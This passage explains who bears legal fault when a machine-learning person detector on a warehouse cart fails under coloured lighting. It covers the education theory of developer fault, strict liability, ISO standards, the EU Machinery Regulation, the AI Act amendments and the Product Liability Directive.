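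End-users need to know the limits they can do something about, through warnings such as "Do not use this cart under coloured lamps". Smart and colleagues prefer specific warnings to broad disclaimers about unpredictable behaviour, which give users no guidance and leave them with large risks.

Some warnings can't work, however specific they are. A driver told to watch a partly automated car and take over in an emergency tends to relax, because the car usually doesn't need help. Smart and colleagues cite a report that even Ford's engineers dozed off while monitoring the company's self-driving cars. They argue that in such cases the product has to be safe whatever the user does, or the company shouldn't release it. An instruction to watch the cart and stop it whenever it misses a red shirt would fail for the same reason.

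### Fault, or liability without fault?

Smart and colleagues turn these duties into a theory of legal fault. Under American negligence law, people are generally at fault if they fail to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Smart and colleagues argue that developers control how much they test and what they tell others, even if they can't fully control a complicated robot. On this view, developers can't excuse every harm by saying that nobody could have predicted what the robot would do, because only the "unknown unknowns" are truly unforeseeable. In this theory, "syntactic failure" sometimes means the developer's failure to tell the buyer about likely recognition errors, rather than the errors themselves.

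Applied to a cart that hits a worker under a blue lamp, the theory would divide the fault roughly like this:

| What happened beforehand | Who is mainly at fault |
|---|---|
| The buyer listed blue lamps, but the developer didn't test them | Developer |
| The developer disclosed the problem, but the buyer told nobody | Buyer |
| The user had a clear warning and a way to follow it, but turned on a blue lamp | User |
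| Nobody mentioned the lighting | Developer and buyer |

The theory must also specify which tests were reasonable. Grimm and colleagues describe the usual legal comparison, in which omitting a precaution is negligent if the risk outweighs the burden of taking it. At ten seconds each, 300 pictures under a blue lamp take 50 minutes, a small burden compared with the risk of running into someone. The full 1,200 hours are harder to demand, especially for rare conditions in which an error does little harm.

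Under *strict liability*, a producer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Smart and colleagues quote four arguments for this from the legal scholar David Vladeck. First, people injured through no fault of their own should receive redress. Second, producers can absorb the cost or spread it through prices. Third, nobody has to pay for a long dispute about fault that may be impossible to establish. Fourth, a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an unpredictable search for someone to blame.

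The paper on the education theory finds the case for strict liability compelling in some contexts and doesn't claim that its own theory is better everywhere. If the warehouse manager received a warning and ignored it, the worker in the red shirt never had a chance to act on it. Strict liability could give the worker a claim against the manufacturer without having to prove which company failed to test the detector or pass on information. The education theory would still help the companies divide the damages, and it gives each of them a reason to find the problem before an accident.

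Smart and colleagues call the theory a "provocation" and admit that it needs much more work. They don't establish which tests matter most or what counts as failing one. They also ask whether developers must collect data everywhere a robot might work, and how anyone can confirm that a simulator matches the real world. Without good answers, they write, we are only postponing the problem.

### Standards and European rules

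For cars, the closest standard is ISO 21448 (2022), which covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but a function is inadequate for the situation. For example, a detector may miss a red shirt under a blue lamp even though the camera works perfectly. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives more specific guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including its training data. Neither covers a warehouse cart, although the cart's developer could borrow their methods.

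The cart falls under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which excludes most road vehicles and machines specially designed for military or police use. The regulation applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, the German federal institute for occupational safety.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and reduce them in a fixed order. They must first eliminate dangers through the design or, if that is impossible, minimise them, then add protective measures, and finally inform users of the risks that remain. A manufacturer that could make the cart slow down for anything person-sized therefore can't put a warning about blue lamps in the manual instead. Manufacturers must also set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment, and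 their sales literature must not contradict the safety information in the instructions. If the instructions exclude use under coloured lamps, the manufacturer can't advertise that the cart recognises red shirts in any light.

It is less clear whether an outside body must check the detector. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires third-party assessment for six categories, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Most detectors stay fixed after training, so it is uncertain whether they qualify. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the legal test depends on a system's capabilities and not only on when it learned. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* also reads the wording as covering AI-based safety systems. But the Regulation's list of safety components has a separate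 entry for software that ensures safety functions, so not all safety software can count as self-evolving. The classification also affects record-keeping, because self-evolving systems must keep data on their safety decisions for a year for the authorities to check.

The rules changed again in July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a machine with a vision system that detects people could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the main technical requirements for such systems into the Machinery Regulation. According to the EU's stated reasons for the law, the European Commission must add these requirements to the Regulation through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers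 may rely on standards developed for the AI Act. The Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full from January 2027.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects to removing machinery from that part of the AI Act, because workers can be injured or killed when AI that protects them fails. The move needn't delay protection, since the AI Act's own requirements for AI in such products now start on the same date in 2028. Whether it weakens protection depends on what the Commission writes, as EUROGIP also points out.

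The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, explicitly including software, that are placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect, so test records can matter even when fault isn't in dispute. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use for a detector that fails under a blue lamp, because a few photographs of a red shirt under one would have revealed the problem.
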